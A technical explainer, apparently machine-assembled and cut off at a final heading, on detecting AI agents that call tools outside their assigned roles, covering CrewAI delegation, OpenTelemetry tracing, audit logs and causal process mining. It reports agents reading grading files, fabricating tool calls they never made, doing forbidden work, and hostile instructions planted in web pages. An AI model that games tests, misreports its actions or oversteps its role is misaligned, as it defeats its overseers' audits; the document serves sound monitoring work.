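# Detecting when an AI agent uses tools outside its assigned role

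## What counts as using a tool outside one's role

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop and lets it act through tools, which are functions such as a database query, a payment order or a plain addition. Developers often build one application from several agents and give each a job, such as planning, looking things up or making changes. Sometimes an agent calls a tool that belongs to a different agent's job. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) called this a "breach of responsibility". They built a small calculator application whose manager agent was instructed only to delegate, but in most runs the manager did arithmetic itself.

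Detecting a tool call outside an agent's role requires a record of which agent called which tool and a statement of which agent was supposed to call it. Both depend on how the system connects agents to tools.

### How a model calls a tool

A language model only produces text. To give it tools, a developer sends the user's message along with a schema for each tool, which contains the tool's name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model calls a tool by writing a request in a fixed structure, such as a request for `addition` with the arguments 1 and 2. The application reads the request, runs the function and sends the result, 3, back to the model, which then requests another tool or writes its answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model sees only the schema and the result, not the function's code.

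Anthropic's servers run a few tools, such as web search, and send the developer's application a record of what ran. Calls to all other tools go through the developer's own code, which can log or refuse them before they run.

### How a framework defines an agent

CrewAI is a widely used Python framework for applications with several agents. According to CrewAI's *Agents*, a page of its documentation, every agent needs three pieces of text: a `role` (its function and expertise), a `goal` (its individual objective) and a `backstory` (context and personality). The `tools` field is optional and defaults to an empty list. Another field, `allow_delegation`, lets the agent hand tasks to other agents and is off by default. A manager and a calculator might look like this:

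```python
manager = Agent(
    role="Manager",
    goal="Deliver correct sums by delegating; never calculate",
    backstory="You coordinate a small team.",
    allow_delegation=True,
)
calculator = Agent(
    role="Calculator",
    goal="Do all arithmetic with the tools provided",
    backstory="You work carefully and show each step.",
    tools=[addition],
)
```

CrewAI puts the three text fields in the prompt and adds its own instructions, including a list of tool names for agents that have tools. CrewAI's *Customizing Prompts* warns developers that they may not know about these added instructions. In the forum thread *Chain of thought modification*, one user posted a logged prompt from February 2025. It first tells the model that it is a "WhatsApp Data Manager", then gives the backstory, the goal and the available tool as plain text. In the example above, "never calculate" would also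 reach the model as plain text, among many other instructions. No code checks the manager's calls against that instruction unless the developer writes it.

A CrewAI role carries no privileges, unlike a role in role-based access control, a computer security method. As NIST, the US standards institute, describes that method, each role has privileges that users receive along with it. An agent's role is best defined as all the text that describes its job and what it must leave to others, not just the text in the `role` field. In the IBM application, that field held only the words "Project Manager", and the ban on calling tools was in the goal and the backstory.

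A similar distinction applies to tools. The declared tool list is what the developer writes into the configuration of an agent or a task. The effective tool list is what the agent can actually call at a given moment, after the framework has combined all declarations. The two can differ. For example, CrewAI accepts tools on tasks as well as on agents, and an answer in the forum thread *Tool Best Practice* explains that a task's tools apply even if the agent's own list is blank.

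### Why the same input gives different runs

A model writes its output one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoder usually draws the next token at random according to them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the agent around the model as a repeating chain:

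state → model output → action → observation → next state

The state includes the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved material and the available tools. The application parses the model's output into an action, the action produces an observation, and both enter the next state. Suppose that at one step the manager delegates with probability 0.6 and calls `addition` with probability 0.4. The same input can then lead to either action, and later steps may differ too.

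Fixing the random numbers would make the draw repeatable only if everything else stayed the same. In a hosted service, other requests in the same batch can shift the probabilities slightly, and live data or a changed memory alters the state. Lowering the temperature, which controls how often the decoder picks a token other than the most likely one, helps only partly. Fournier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models remained notably unstable at a temperature of zero.

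Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much tool calls vary between runs of the same task. The experiment ran 19 tasks ten times each on six models, at temperature 1.0. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the IBM application, produced an average of 3.3 different tool sequences per task. The other five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged between 1.6 and 2.2. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60 percent of the time. Newer models may well be more consistent. The experiment also gave single agents a common set of tools, so a different sequence did not mean that an agent had used a tool outside its role. But the variation shows that one run without a violation is weak evidence that an agent with access to a tool outside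 its role won't use it.

### The definition as a set difference

Take the manager and the calculator from the code above and run the application three times. An event log, a table with one row per tool call, might come out like this:

| Run | Time | Agent | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:02 | Calculator | addition |
| 2 | 10:04:17 | Manager | addition |
| 3 | 10:09:40 | Calculator | addition |

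Let *O* be the set of (agent, tool) pairs observed in the log, and *G* the set of pairs that the specification grants. The breaches are the pairs in *O* that are missing from *G*:

*B* = *O* \ *G*

Here *O* contains (Calculator, addition) and (Manager, addition), while *G* contains only (Calculator, addition), so *B* = {(Manager, addition)}. The log records this pair in run 2.

In run 2 the manager made a direct call, meaning it used the tool itself. In runs 1 and 3 it passed the work to the calculator, which made a delegated call. The manager started all three additions, but only the direct call is a breach, because the manager's job is to delegate. The method therefore needs a log that records which agent made each call. If the log recorded the agent that started the work instead, all three rows would read "Manager".

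A set of pairs omits how often each pair occurred, in what order, and with what arguments, so a manager that calculates once in a thousand runs yields the same *B* as one that calculates in every run. A pair that the specification grants but no agent uses is not a breach, though a careful developer might remove the grant.

*O* can be computed mechanically, but *G* takes judgement because somebody has to turn a prose specification into pairs. Fournier and colleagues describe a breach as a call to a tool that "does not correspond to its role according to the application specification". An instruction never to calculate clearly excludes `addition`. But two developers could disagree about whether "You coordinate a small team" allows the manager to open a calendar, so a disputed entry in *B* may well come from a gap in the specification.

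### Three boundaries that can disagree

Three things limit each agent: the wording of its role, its effective tool list, and the work it has been assigned. Developers often set these at different times, and nothing forces them to match. A tool call can exceed any one of these limits and stay within the other two.

The manager's role text forbids calculating, but a colleague later assigns it the task "add the two subtotals" and attaches the `addition` tool. If the manager calls `addition`, the call counts as a breach because the role text forbids it, even though the tool is on the manager's effective list and the task is its own. The sensible fix may be to rewrite the role.

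For the tool list, suppose the developer forgets to give the calculator a division tool. Its role covers all arithmetic and its current task is 8 ÷ 4, so the model requests `division` anyway. The application has no such function to run for this agent and returns an error. Requests outside the effective list always fail, because the list consists of whatever the agent can call. CrewAI's developers evidently anticipated such requests, since the prompt in the forum log includes the instruction "NEVER make up tools that are not listed here".

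In the last case, an agent uses a permitted tool on work assigned to another agent. Two calculator agents share an application and each has one invoice to total, but the first also totals the second's. Its role is to add up invoices and `addition` is on its tool list, but that invoice was assigned to the other agent. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes the same gap in incident response, where an agent with the coordinator role can act on the whole queue of incidents although the rota assigns it only one. Assignments there change by the hour with the task, much faster than the permissions attached to the role.

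The choice of *G* determines which of these crossings an audit can find. If an auditor fills *G* from the effective tool lists, *B* is always empty, because every call that ran used a tool on the calling agent's list at the time. The audit therefore misses the manager, which it would catch if *G* were filled from the roles. Neither version catches the calculator with the wrong invoice, because an (agent, tool) pair doesn't include the invoice.

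### Causes, and neighbouring terms

An agent can use a tool outside its role without an attacker or any ill intent. Fournier and colleagues treat the unwanted variation as an accident of random generation and loosely written specifications. But an attacker can produce the same row in the log, (Manager, addition), for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. An investigator can therefore use a breach to decide where to look, but can't determine the cause from the breach alone.

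Other papers define the boundary differently. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling errors in agent workflows, lists "role violation", an agent acting outside its designated role. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, use "role drift" for a single turn in which an agent exercises another role's authority. This can happen without any tool, as when a verifier starts to plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures from the user's side, counts 52 "role boundary violations", 0.8 percent of its sample, compared with 498 cases (7.5 percent) in which an agent went beyond the scope of its task. In one of the 52, a user wanted advice and the agent edited the deliverable instead. The low share is weak evidence of how often agents take over one another's tools, because users mostly see the result and seldom see which agent made which call.

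### Why it matters when the answer is right

A manager agent that correctly adds 1 and 2 itself does almost no harm and saves the application a round of delegation. But with other tools, the division into roles is itself a safeguard.

Organisations split some jobs so that no one person can misuse a system alone. A glossary entry, NIST's *SoD* (for separation of duty), gives the example of a paycheck: whoever authorises it should not be able to prepare it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with five other cyber security agencies from allied countries, carries the idea over to agents and recommends separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" with clear boundaries. If the agent that prepares payments also calls the approval tool, the payment may be perfectly correct, but nothing independent has looked at it.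 (Two agents on the same model are a weaker pair of eyes than two people to begin with, since they may share the same mistakes.)

Checks can also be lost when an agent uses a tool outside its role. Developers often write a check into one agent's prompt, such as telling the payment agent to compare the amount with the invoice before paying. Another agent that calls the payment tool directly may never have received that instruction. Settings can be lost in the same way. The IBM researchers ran their calculator agent at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps output fairly steady, but set no temperature for the manager agent that ended up doing much of the calculating.

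Using tools outside a role also makes the audit trail less reliable. An auditor who knows only the roles will assume that the calculator agent produced every figure. If the manager produced some of them, people will test the wrong agent, count the errors against it and eventually try to fix it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a more serious case, in which an intruder acts through a trusted procurement agent and the logs look legitimate, which delays detection. Even without an attacker, a log can mislead in the same way when an agent steps outside its role, if it lists each call under the agent responsible for the task instead of the agent that made the call.

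A correct answer on one run also doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the next. Yagubyan ran each combination of model and task ten times and scored every run for correctness. In combinations where the ten runs used nearly the same sequence of tools, 90.2 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 percent where the sequences varied more. This is a correlation, and hard tasks may cause both the variation and the errors. Still, if an agent sometimes delegates a job and sometimes does it alone, the application's developer may have tested only one of those behaviors.

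## Recording tool calls and telling direct from delegated use

Many logs don't record which agent requested each tool call, so an auditor can't use them to find a breach of responsibility. A developer who puts a print statement inside the `addition` function gets the time and the numbers, but not the name of the requesting agent, because the function doesn't receive it.

### What each row of the log must hold

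For every call, the log should record the run, the time, the calling agent, the tool, the arguments, the result, and the parent call or task that led to it. The agent and the tool are enough to compute the set of breaches. With the run and the time, an auditor can also count how often a breach occurs and see what led up to it. The auditor needs the arguments to catch an agent using a calculator to total another agent's invoice. The parent shows whether the call was delegated.

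Developers often log an error status instead of the tool's result. Standard monitoring tools record HTTP status and exception type by default, according to tianpan.co's *Agent Identifiability* (2026), a blog post on tracing. The post describes runs that finish without an exception even though a critic agent rejected every worker's output. When an agent breaches its role by calling the payment tool, it also makes a large difference whether the payment went through or was refused.

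### How OpenTelemetry records agents and tools

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the records software keeps of its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time, an ID and the ID of the span that contains it. Spans from one request normally share a trace ID, so a program can assemble them into a tree. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, July 2025) still found no widely adopted conventions for tracing agents, but OpenTelemetry has since expanded its own considerably.

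An `invoke_agent` span, which OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines, covers a stretch of work by one agent. An `execute_tool` span covers one tool call, and its definition is in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Between them they can carry everything the log needs:

| Log field | Where OpenTelemetry puts it | Recorded by default? |
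|---|---|---|
| Run | Trace ID | Yes |
| Time | Start and end of the span | Yes |
| Calling agent | `gen_ai.agent.name` on the `invoke_agent` span | If available |
| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` on the `execute_tool` span | Recommended |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | No |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
| Parent | Parent span ID | Yes, unless the link breaks |

There is also a `gen_ai.conversation.id`, but one conversation can contain several runs, so it is a poor substitute for the trace ID.

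In the April 2026 text, the field list for `execute_tool` contains no agent name, so an auditor has to take it from the nearest `invoke_agent` span above the call. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents*, the documentation of a monitoring service, asks developers to put `gen_ai.agent.name` on every agent span instead. This is safer because the name is still recorded if the links between spans are lost.

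The agent name on an `invoke_agent` span can refer to either the calling agent or the receiving agent. OpenTelemetry titles the span `invoke_agent` followed by the agent's name, which suggests the receiver. Honeycomb's documentation, however, defines the field as the name of the agent that emits the span, and its instrumentation guide has the calling agent emit `invoke_agent`. A developer who follows both literally will record the caller, although Honeycomb's own sample configuration records the receiver. Suppose a manager agent invokes a calculator agent, which adds two numbers, and the tool span has no agent name of its own. An auditor who checks the parent span will see "Calculator" if it names the receiver, but if it names the caller, the auditor will see "Manager" and report a breach that never happened.

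OpenTelemetry doesn't record tool arguments and results unless the developer opts in, and it warns that they may contain sensitive information. For prompts and model outputs in production, it recommends storing them separately with their own access controls and putting only a reference on the span. The same approach would suit tool arguments.

Two other opt-in fields are worth storing for an audit. `gen_ai.system_instructions` records the instructions the agent received, which usually contain much of its role text. `gen_ai.tool.definitions` records the effective tool list, which OpenTelemetry describes as the tool definitions "available to the GenAI agent or model". An auditor who has both fields doesn't need to reconstruct the instructions or tool list from a configuration file that may have changed since.

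Even a well-configured log can have gaps. Application code often runs tools directly, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for any that the automatic instrumentation misses. A tool without a span leaves no row in the log, so the audit will miss any breach involving it. Sampling also creates gaps. Moshkovich and Zeltyn suggest it to keep the volume of traces manageable, together with rules that keep more data when something looks abnormal, whereas Honeycomb advises against sampling agent traces. Honeycomb's advice is better here, because a manager that breaches its role by adding numbers itself doesn't look abnormal if the sum is correct. If this happens in one run out of a thousand and the developer keeps one trace in ten, ten thousand runs will produce about ten breaches, and only about one will be in the log.

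The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and 1.41 split `invoke_agent` into one span for remote agents and one for agents in the same process. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. A developer should store the conventions' version number with the log, because a query written for one version may find nothing in logs that use another.

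### Delegation in CrewAI, step by step

In CrewAI's hierarchical process, a manager agent distributes the work. A long answer in the forum thread *Does hierarchical process even work?* traces the mechanism through the framework's source code, and CrewAI's *Collaboration* gives the official names of the tools. With the manager and calculator as the example, it goes like this:

1. The developer sets `process=Process.hierarchical` and lists the worker agents. The manager stays off that list. The developer either supplies it separately or names a model, in which case CrewAI creates a default manager.
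2. When the manager starts on a task, CrewAI adds two tools to its list. `Delegate work to coworker` takes a task, some context and a coworker's name. `Ask question to coworker` takes a question in place of the task. CrewAI writes the names of the available coworkers into the tools' descriptions.
3. The manager's model requests `Delegate work to coworker` with the task "add 1 and 2" and the coworker "Calculator".
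4. CrewAI looks up the calculator and creates a temporary task for it.
5. The calculator's model requests `addition` with 1 and 2. The application runs the function and returns 3 to the calculator.
6. The calculator writes its answer, and CrewAI passes it to the manager as the result of the delegation tool. The manager can then delegate something else, ask a question or write the final answer.

A manager whose declared tool list is empty therefore still has at least two tools. The specification has to grant it both, or an audit will report every proper delegation as a breach.

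The calculator also receives much less information than the manager. A tool description that a user posted in the thread *How you define the Manager agent in the Crew* tells the manager to share all the information it has, because coworkers "know nothing about the question". When the calculator adds the wrong numbers, the arguments of the delegation call show whether the manager sent it the wrong ones.

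If the instrumentation covers every step, the delegated addition and the direct one produce different trees:

```text
Delegated call
invoke_agent Manager
  execute_tool Delegate work to coworker
    invoke_agent Calculator
      execute_tool addition

Direct call
invoke_agent Manager
  execute_tool addition
```

To find which agent called `addition`, an auditor starts at that call and moves up the trace to the nearest `invoke_agent` span. If a delegation appears above that span, another agent handed the work to the caller.

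In April 2026, OpenTelemetry contributor Krishnachaitanyakc objected that nesting doesn't prove delegation, because the application may have started the inner agent for an unrelated reason while the outer one was active. *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans* proposes a new field with the value `agent` when another agent delegated the work and `direct` when a user or ordinary code started it. The field records how the agent started, so a calculator agent working for the manager gets the value `agent` even though it calls `addition` itself. The objection is weaker for CrewAI, where the delegation tool's span sits between the two agents and records the request. It applies fully to frameworks in which one agent can start inside another without a delegation call.

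### Handoffs and agents as tools

CrewAI's delegation is a variant of a common design in which developers wrap an agent as a function for other agents to call. *Agents as Tools*, from the documentation of the Strands Agents framework, describes an "orchestrator" that talks to the user and calls specialised agents like any other tool. Each wrapped agent has its own tool name, such as `calculator_agent`. CrewAI instead gives the manager one delegation tool for all coworkers and puts the coworker's name in the arguments. If argument logging is switched off, the manager's row in a CrewAI log shows that it delegated, but not to whom.

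In a handoff, the first agent passes the conversation to a second agent and stops participating. The second agent normally reads everything so far, calls whatever tools it needs and answers the user itself. Krishnachaitanyakc lists how frameworks signal a handoff, for example with a `Handoff` object in OpenAI's Agents SDK and a call to `transfer_to_agent()` in Google's ADK.

| Design | What the calculator receives | Where its answer goes | Manager's row in the log | Correct caller of `addition` |
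|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI delegation | A temporary task and the manager's context | To the manager | `Delegate work to coworker` | Calculator |
| Agent as tool | The arguments of the call | To the manager | `calculator_agent` | Calculator |
| Handoff | Usually the whole conversation | Usually to the user | A transfer, if the framework logs it | Calculator |

The correct caller is the same in each design, but the typical mistakes differ. If a developer instruments only the manager, the log of a wrapped agent shows the call to `calculator_agent` and the result 3, but not which tools the calculator used. After a handoff, the more likely mistake is recording the previous agent's name. An application that sets the agent's name only once, at the start of the conversation, will keep logging the calculator's actions under "Manager".

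### An invented log

Suppose a user twice asks the application to add 1 and 2 and multiply the result by 4. The calculator has the tools `addition` and `multiplication`. The manager's role forbids calculating, but somebody has attached `addition` to its task, so it can call the function. The following log is invented:

| Call | Run | Time | Caller | Tool | Arguments | Result | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
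| 1 | A | 14:00:02 | Manager | Delegate work to coworker | Calculator, "add 1 and 2" | 3 | User's task |
| 2 | A | 14:00:05 | Calculator | addition | 1, 2 | 3 | Call 1 |
| 3 | A | 14:00:09 | Manager | Delegate work to coworker | Calculator, "multiply 3 by 4" | 12 | User's task |
| 4 | A | 14:00:12 | Calculator | multiplication | 3, 4 | 12 | Call 3 |
| 5 | B | 14:20:02 | Manager | addition | 1, 2 | 3 | User's task |
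| 6 | B | 14:20:06 | Manager | Delegate work to coworker | Calculator, "multiply 3 by 4" | 12 | User's task |
| 7 | B | 14:20:09 | Calculator | multiplication | 3, 4 | 12 | Call 6 |

In run A the manager delegates the addition, and the calculator carries it out in call 2. In run B the manager adds the numbers itself, in call 5. The log contains four different pairs of agent and tool:

*O* = {(Manager, Delegate work to coworker), (Calculator, addition), (Calculator, multiplication), (Manager, addition)}

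The specification grants the first three, which leaves *B* = {(Manager, addition)}.

The developer could not tell the two runs apart from their final answers alone, because both are 12. A log written from inside the arithmetic functions would not help either, because both runs would produce the same entries, one `addition` and one `multiplication` with identical arguments and results.

Also recording the delegation tool's name would help a little, since run A has two delegations and run B has one. But a manager can also delegate both steps at once, and that run would contain the same three tool names as run B, just in a different order. Order is a weak clue once several agents work in parallel. Later analysis can't recover the caller if the log never recorded it, even by inferring a causal graph from thousands of runs.

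### Wrong names and broken links

Logs kept outside the application often record only a shared account. If the manager and the calculator query a database with the same credential, the database's log shows one user for both. Agents on a personal computer typically act with their user's privileges, so the operating system's records may attribute all of the agents' actions to the user. Giving each agent its own credentials fixes this. Where that isn't practical, the developer can send the tool call's ID with the query and use it to join the application's log to the database's.

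The vendor publication TinyFish points out that OpenTelemetry's agent fields identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it to act or under what constraints. Even with better names, an auditor could learn from these fields that the calculator made a payment, for instance, but not whether anyone had assigned it that payment.

Logs can also list a parent agent as the caller when its child made the call. Honeycomb warns against this and says that each subagent should have its own name. But its sample configuration for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the same problem. It names every span "Claude Code" except the one that starts a subagent, so the subagent's own tool calls keep the parent's name. Claude Code also labels the start of a subagent as `execute_tool`, so it looks like any other tool call unless the developer turns on detailed logging, which adds the subagent's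 type.

Links between agents break more easily than names do. tianpan.co's *The Distributed Trace That Goes Dark at the Agent Handoff* (2026) describes a planner handing work to a specialist. The trace stops there because the trace ID is lost in the handoff, and the specialist's calls appear in a separate trace with no parent.

Other systems keep only part of the link between parent and sub-agent calls. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal for the web publishing system Drupal, describes a thread ID shared by parent and sub-agent calls, which groups them but doesn't distinguish them. *OpenTelemetry Tracing Fidelity*, a design document for the agent framework AgentEnsemble, covers a worker that delegates again. The second delegation carries no ID for the first, and the trace attaches it to the overall task, which makes the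 tree "flatter than reality".

A broken link hides who asked for a tool call, which matters when an agent delegates work to reach a tool it isn't allowed to use. It doesn't change which calls count as breaches, as long as every call carries the right agent's name.

### Calls that never ran, and actions that no call shows

A model can write that it called `addition` and got 3 even though no function ran. The online field guide theorydelta calls this "silent tool fabrication" and reports that CrewAI's maintainers closed an issue about it as not planned in April 2026. If an application builds its log from the model's text, the log will list these calls as real.

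CrewAI's documentation includes sample code for monitoring collaboration. The code searches an agent's output for the words "Delegate work to coworker" and, if it finds them, prints that a delegation occurred. An agent that mentions the tool without using it would trigger the same message.

The code that runs the function should write the row instead. If the application also saves the model's requests, it can match them to executions through `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, and a request with no matching execution never ran.

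A log of tool calls won't show every calculation, because a model can add 1 and 2 without requesting a tool. A manager that does this disobeys an instruction never to calculate, but it hasn't committed a breach of responsibility in the sense used here, because it hasn't made a tool call.

The opposite problem arises when one call sets off many actions. If an agent with command-line access runs a helper script, its trajectory (the full record of one run, from input to final output) shows a single command. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that reads a user's private SSH keys and uploads them. The trajectory would not show which files the script read or which server it contacted.

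Their system, published in October 2026, observes the agent from outside. It runs the agent in an isolated environment and records the agent's network traffic and system calls (a program's requests to the operating system), along with those of every process the agent starts. This record doesn't depend on what the agent reports about itself.

Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three recent models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 18 percent of the cases where all three runs passed the tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task, and in 7 percent it read the grading files. A check of final answers would have passed all of these cases. In a separate experiment with malicious instructions, fixed rules applied to the system calls caught four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. The monitoring didn't measurably slow the agents down.

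AgentSpy can attribute an action to a process, but not necessarily to a role. OpenTelemetry gives CrewAI as an example of a framework whose agents run in the same process, so a system call from that process could come from either the manager or the calculator. `addition` is also a plain function that needs no file or network access, so AgentSpy may have nothing distinctive to record. The application's log is much better evidence for the calculator example. For agents that can run scripts, a developer needs both the application's log and AgentSpy's record.

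### When delegation fails and the manager does the work

Sometimes a manager agent uses the wrong tool because it can't reach other agents. In the forum thread *Issue*, a CrewAI user describes a manager that couldn't find its coworkers and did the tasks itself, even though its backstory told it to delegate tasks rather than perform them directly.

Another user, in *Hierarchical Process*, posted the error message from a similar application. The manager had correctly asked to delegate to `report_writer`, but the tool rejected the name and listed the manager's own role as the only option. This manager kept trying until it timed out. One reply explains that when a developer configures the process in YAML, CrewAI often builds the delegation tool without the list of coworkers. Naming the coworkers in the backstory, a common workaround, may help the model choose the right name, but the tool still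 rejects it. Another reply disagrees, saying the workaround works most of the time.

In April 2026, CrewAI's maintainers closed a bug report about broken delegation with no fix planned, according to theorydelta. *Why CrewAI’s Manager-Worker Architecture Fails*, an article in Towards Data Science, argues more broadly that CrewAI carries out the tasks in sequence and that the manager doesn't effectively coordinate anything. These are users' accounts and may not hold for every version or configuration. Still, the line `process=Process.hierarchical` isn't enough for an auditor to conclude that any delegation took place.

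If the manager adds the numbers itself after a failed delegation, the call is still a breach, because the manager's role forbids it. But the repair is different, since a stricter prompt won't help a manager whose delegation tool rejects every coworker. The log should therefore include failed calls, with the error in OpenTelemetry's `error.type` field, so that the auditor can see `Delegate work to coworker` fail just before the manager calls `addition`. If the log kept only successful calls, the manager would seem to have ignored its instructions.

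## Building the causal graph from the log

A log that names the caller of every tool is enough to find every breach. A developer fixing a breach will usually also want to know where in a run it happens, what comes before it, and how often the agents take another route. To help with this, Fournier and colleagues draw two graphs from the event log. The frequency graph shows which calls tend to follow which, and the causal graph is an attempt to show which calls depend on which.

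Both graphs start from the same table. The analyst joins the agent and the tool into one name, such as "Manager: addition", and treats that name as the activity. The run number groups the activities into traces, where a trace is the sequence of activities in one run. Joining the names makes the nodes the observed pairs *O*, so the manager's breach is visible as a node even without the arrows. If the activity were the tool name alone, additions by the manager and the calculator would share a node.

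### The frequency graph

Process mining is a set of techniques for reconstructing how an organisation works from its event logs. The heuristics miner, which Weijters, van der Aalst and Alves de Medeiros, in *Process Mining with the HeuristicsMiner Algorithm*, describe, is one of them. It counts how often one activity comes directly after another. Write |*a* > *b*| for the number of times *b* directly follows *a*. The dependency measure is then:

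*a* ⇒ *b* = (|*a* > *b*| − |*b* > *a*|) / (|*a* > *b*| + |*b* > *a*| + 1)

Suppose the calculator's division comes directly after its multiplication in 90 runs and directly before it in 4. The measure is (90 − 4) / (90 + 4 + 1) = 86/95, or about 0.91. The result lies between −1 and 1, and the extra 1 in the denominator pulls it closer to 0 when there are few observations. Five observations in one direction and none in the other give 5/6, or about 0.83, while fifty and none give 50/51, or about 0.98.

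By default, the miner draws an arrow only if the measure is above 0.9, which requires at least ten observations even if the order never reverses. But every activity except the first must have a predecessor, and every activity except the last must have a successor, so the miner keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each, whatever its score. If a manager adds numbers in three runs out of a thousand, that activity therefore stays connected to the graph, but some of the arrows into and out of it may be missing.

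Weijters and colleagues show the effect on 1,000 traces from a process they had designed, with two rare routes that occurred 25 and 20 times. The default settings missed both routes, but looser settings found them. After the researchers corrupted 5 percent of the traces, the looser settings still found the rare routes but also added a false arrow. An auditor of agents should probably choose the looser settings, since a rare route may be the breach and checking a false arrow only requires looking at a few raw runs.

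The measure can miss the link between a manager and its workers when the manager delegates repeatedly. In run A of the invented log above, the manager delegates, the calculator adds, the manager delegates again and the calculator multiplies. In fifty runs like this, delegation comes directly before the calculator's addition fifty times and directly after it fifty times, so the measure is 0/101 and the two seem unlinked. The miner has a second formula for such two-step loops, which counts the pattern *a*, *b*, *a* and gives 50/51 here. An analyst who writes only the first formula by hand will miss the link.

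### Following without depending

The frequency graph is built on order, and order can mislead. Fournier, Limonad and colleagues (2023), in *The WHY in Business Processes*, use the end of a loan application as their example. Once the bank accepts the application, it emails the client and sends the records to the archive. Neither step waits for the other, but archiving takes longer. In one of their simulations the times were as follows:

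| Step | Time in the log | Random part, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Start + *D*₁ | 2 to 4 |
| Email | Accept + *D*₂ | 7 to 9 |
| Archive | Accept + *D*₃ | 10 to 12 |

The email is always sent before archiving, so every case in the log has the sequence Accept, Email, Archive. With 9,999 cases, the dependency measure from Email to Archive is 9,999/10,000. The heuristics miner draws a straight line through the three steps, although archiving depends only on acceptance. A reader of that graph might try to archive sooner by speeding up the emails, which would have no effect.

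The causal view should show a fork instead, with arrows from Accept to Email and from Accept to Archive. In this method, an arrow from *A* to *B* means that the time *A* runs determines the time *B* runs. Delaying *A* would therefore delay *B*, but not the reverse.

### How LiNGAM finds the direction

The IBM researchers use an existing algorithm called LiNGAM, short for Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model. The only variables are the times of the activities, and the model for two of them is:

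*t*(*A*) = *e*₁

*t*(*B*) = β · *t*(*A*) + *e*₂

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent random terms, such as how long each step takes. If *B* starts when *A* finishes, β is 1.

The correlation between late acceptance and late emails is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which causes the other. LiNGAM therefore fits a line in each direction and checks whether the errors are independent of the predictor variable, as they are in the correct direction.

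The numbers in the table show why this works. All times here are measured from the start of the case. The email always follows acceptance by 7 to 9 seconds, so the error in predicting the email's time doesn't depend on when acceptance happened. In the reverse direction, an email at 9 seconds means acceptance came at exactly 2 seconds, and an email at 13 seconds means exactly 4, but an email at 11 seconds is compatible with any acceptance time from 2 to 4. The error in predicting acceptance is therefore small at both ends and large in the middle. Because this error depends on the email's time, LiNGAM rejects the reverse direction.

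LiNGAM needs non-Gaussian noise. If the noise followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the errors would look unrelated in both directions, and the method could not tell cause from effect. Analysts can check the noise with a standard test of normality, as Fournier and colleagues did on their hospital data.

With three steps, LiNGAM also has to allow for shared causes. Email and Archive are correlated because both wait for Accept. Subtracting the time of acceptance from each leaves only *D*₂ and *D*₃, which are unrelated, so there is no arrow between Email and Archive. The published procedure runs LiNGAM on one pair of activities at a time. Taken literally, this is risky because fitting Email and Archive alone leaves out Accept. Fitting all the activities together is safer.

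The analyst can measure each event's time from the start of the run or from the previous event. For agents, the start of the run is the better choice. When Fournier and colleagues measured from the previous event on real data, doing so cut off chains of three or more steps and removed every fork and join from the result.

### How well it worked on business processes

The researchers first tested the method on simulated logs of 9,999 cases each. LiNGAM recovered the fork in every version of the loan example, with coefficients close to the true value of 1. The heuristics miner put the steps in a single sequence when the email came first in all cases or all but a handful. It found the fork only after the researchers shortened archiving to 8 to 10 seconds, so that the email and archiving steps often swapped order. LiNGAM also recovered a join, where closing the application depended on both the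 email and the archive, and a third pattern, where one step affected another both directly and through a step in between.

These simulations met LiNGAM's assumptions, since the researchers generated the times from linear equations with non-Gaussian noise and logged every common cause. The results show that the method works under those assumptions, but not how often the assumptions hold in practice.

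Two real logs are harder to judge because nobody knows the true graph. One covers 1,050 hospital patients with symptoms of sepsis. Process mining put registration, general triage and sepsis triage in a single sequence. LiNGAM drew arrows from registration to both kinds of triage and none between them, which makes medical sense because screening at registration can trigger both. But the researchers noticed that sepsis triage sometimes came long after a quick general triage, and suggested a shortage of doctors as the reason. The log doesn't record how many doctors were free, and a shortage could delay several steps at once, so it may be the kind of hidden common cause that LiNGAM assumes doesn't exist.

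The other log covers payment requests at a university. In 136 cases, an administrator, a budget owner and a supervisor all had to approve a request after an earlier rejection. Because the supervisor approved last, the process graph made it look as if any delay came from them. According to LiNGAM, the timing of the final payment step also depended partly on when the administrator had approved. That is a useful lead for investigating delays, though no one tested it by changing the administrator's timing.

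### Merging several graphs into one

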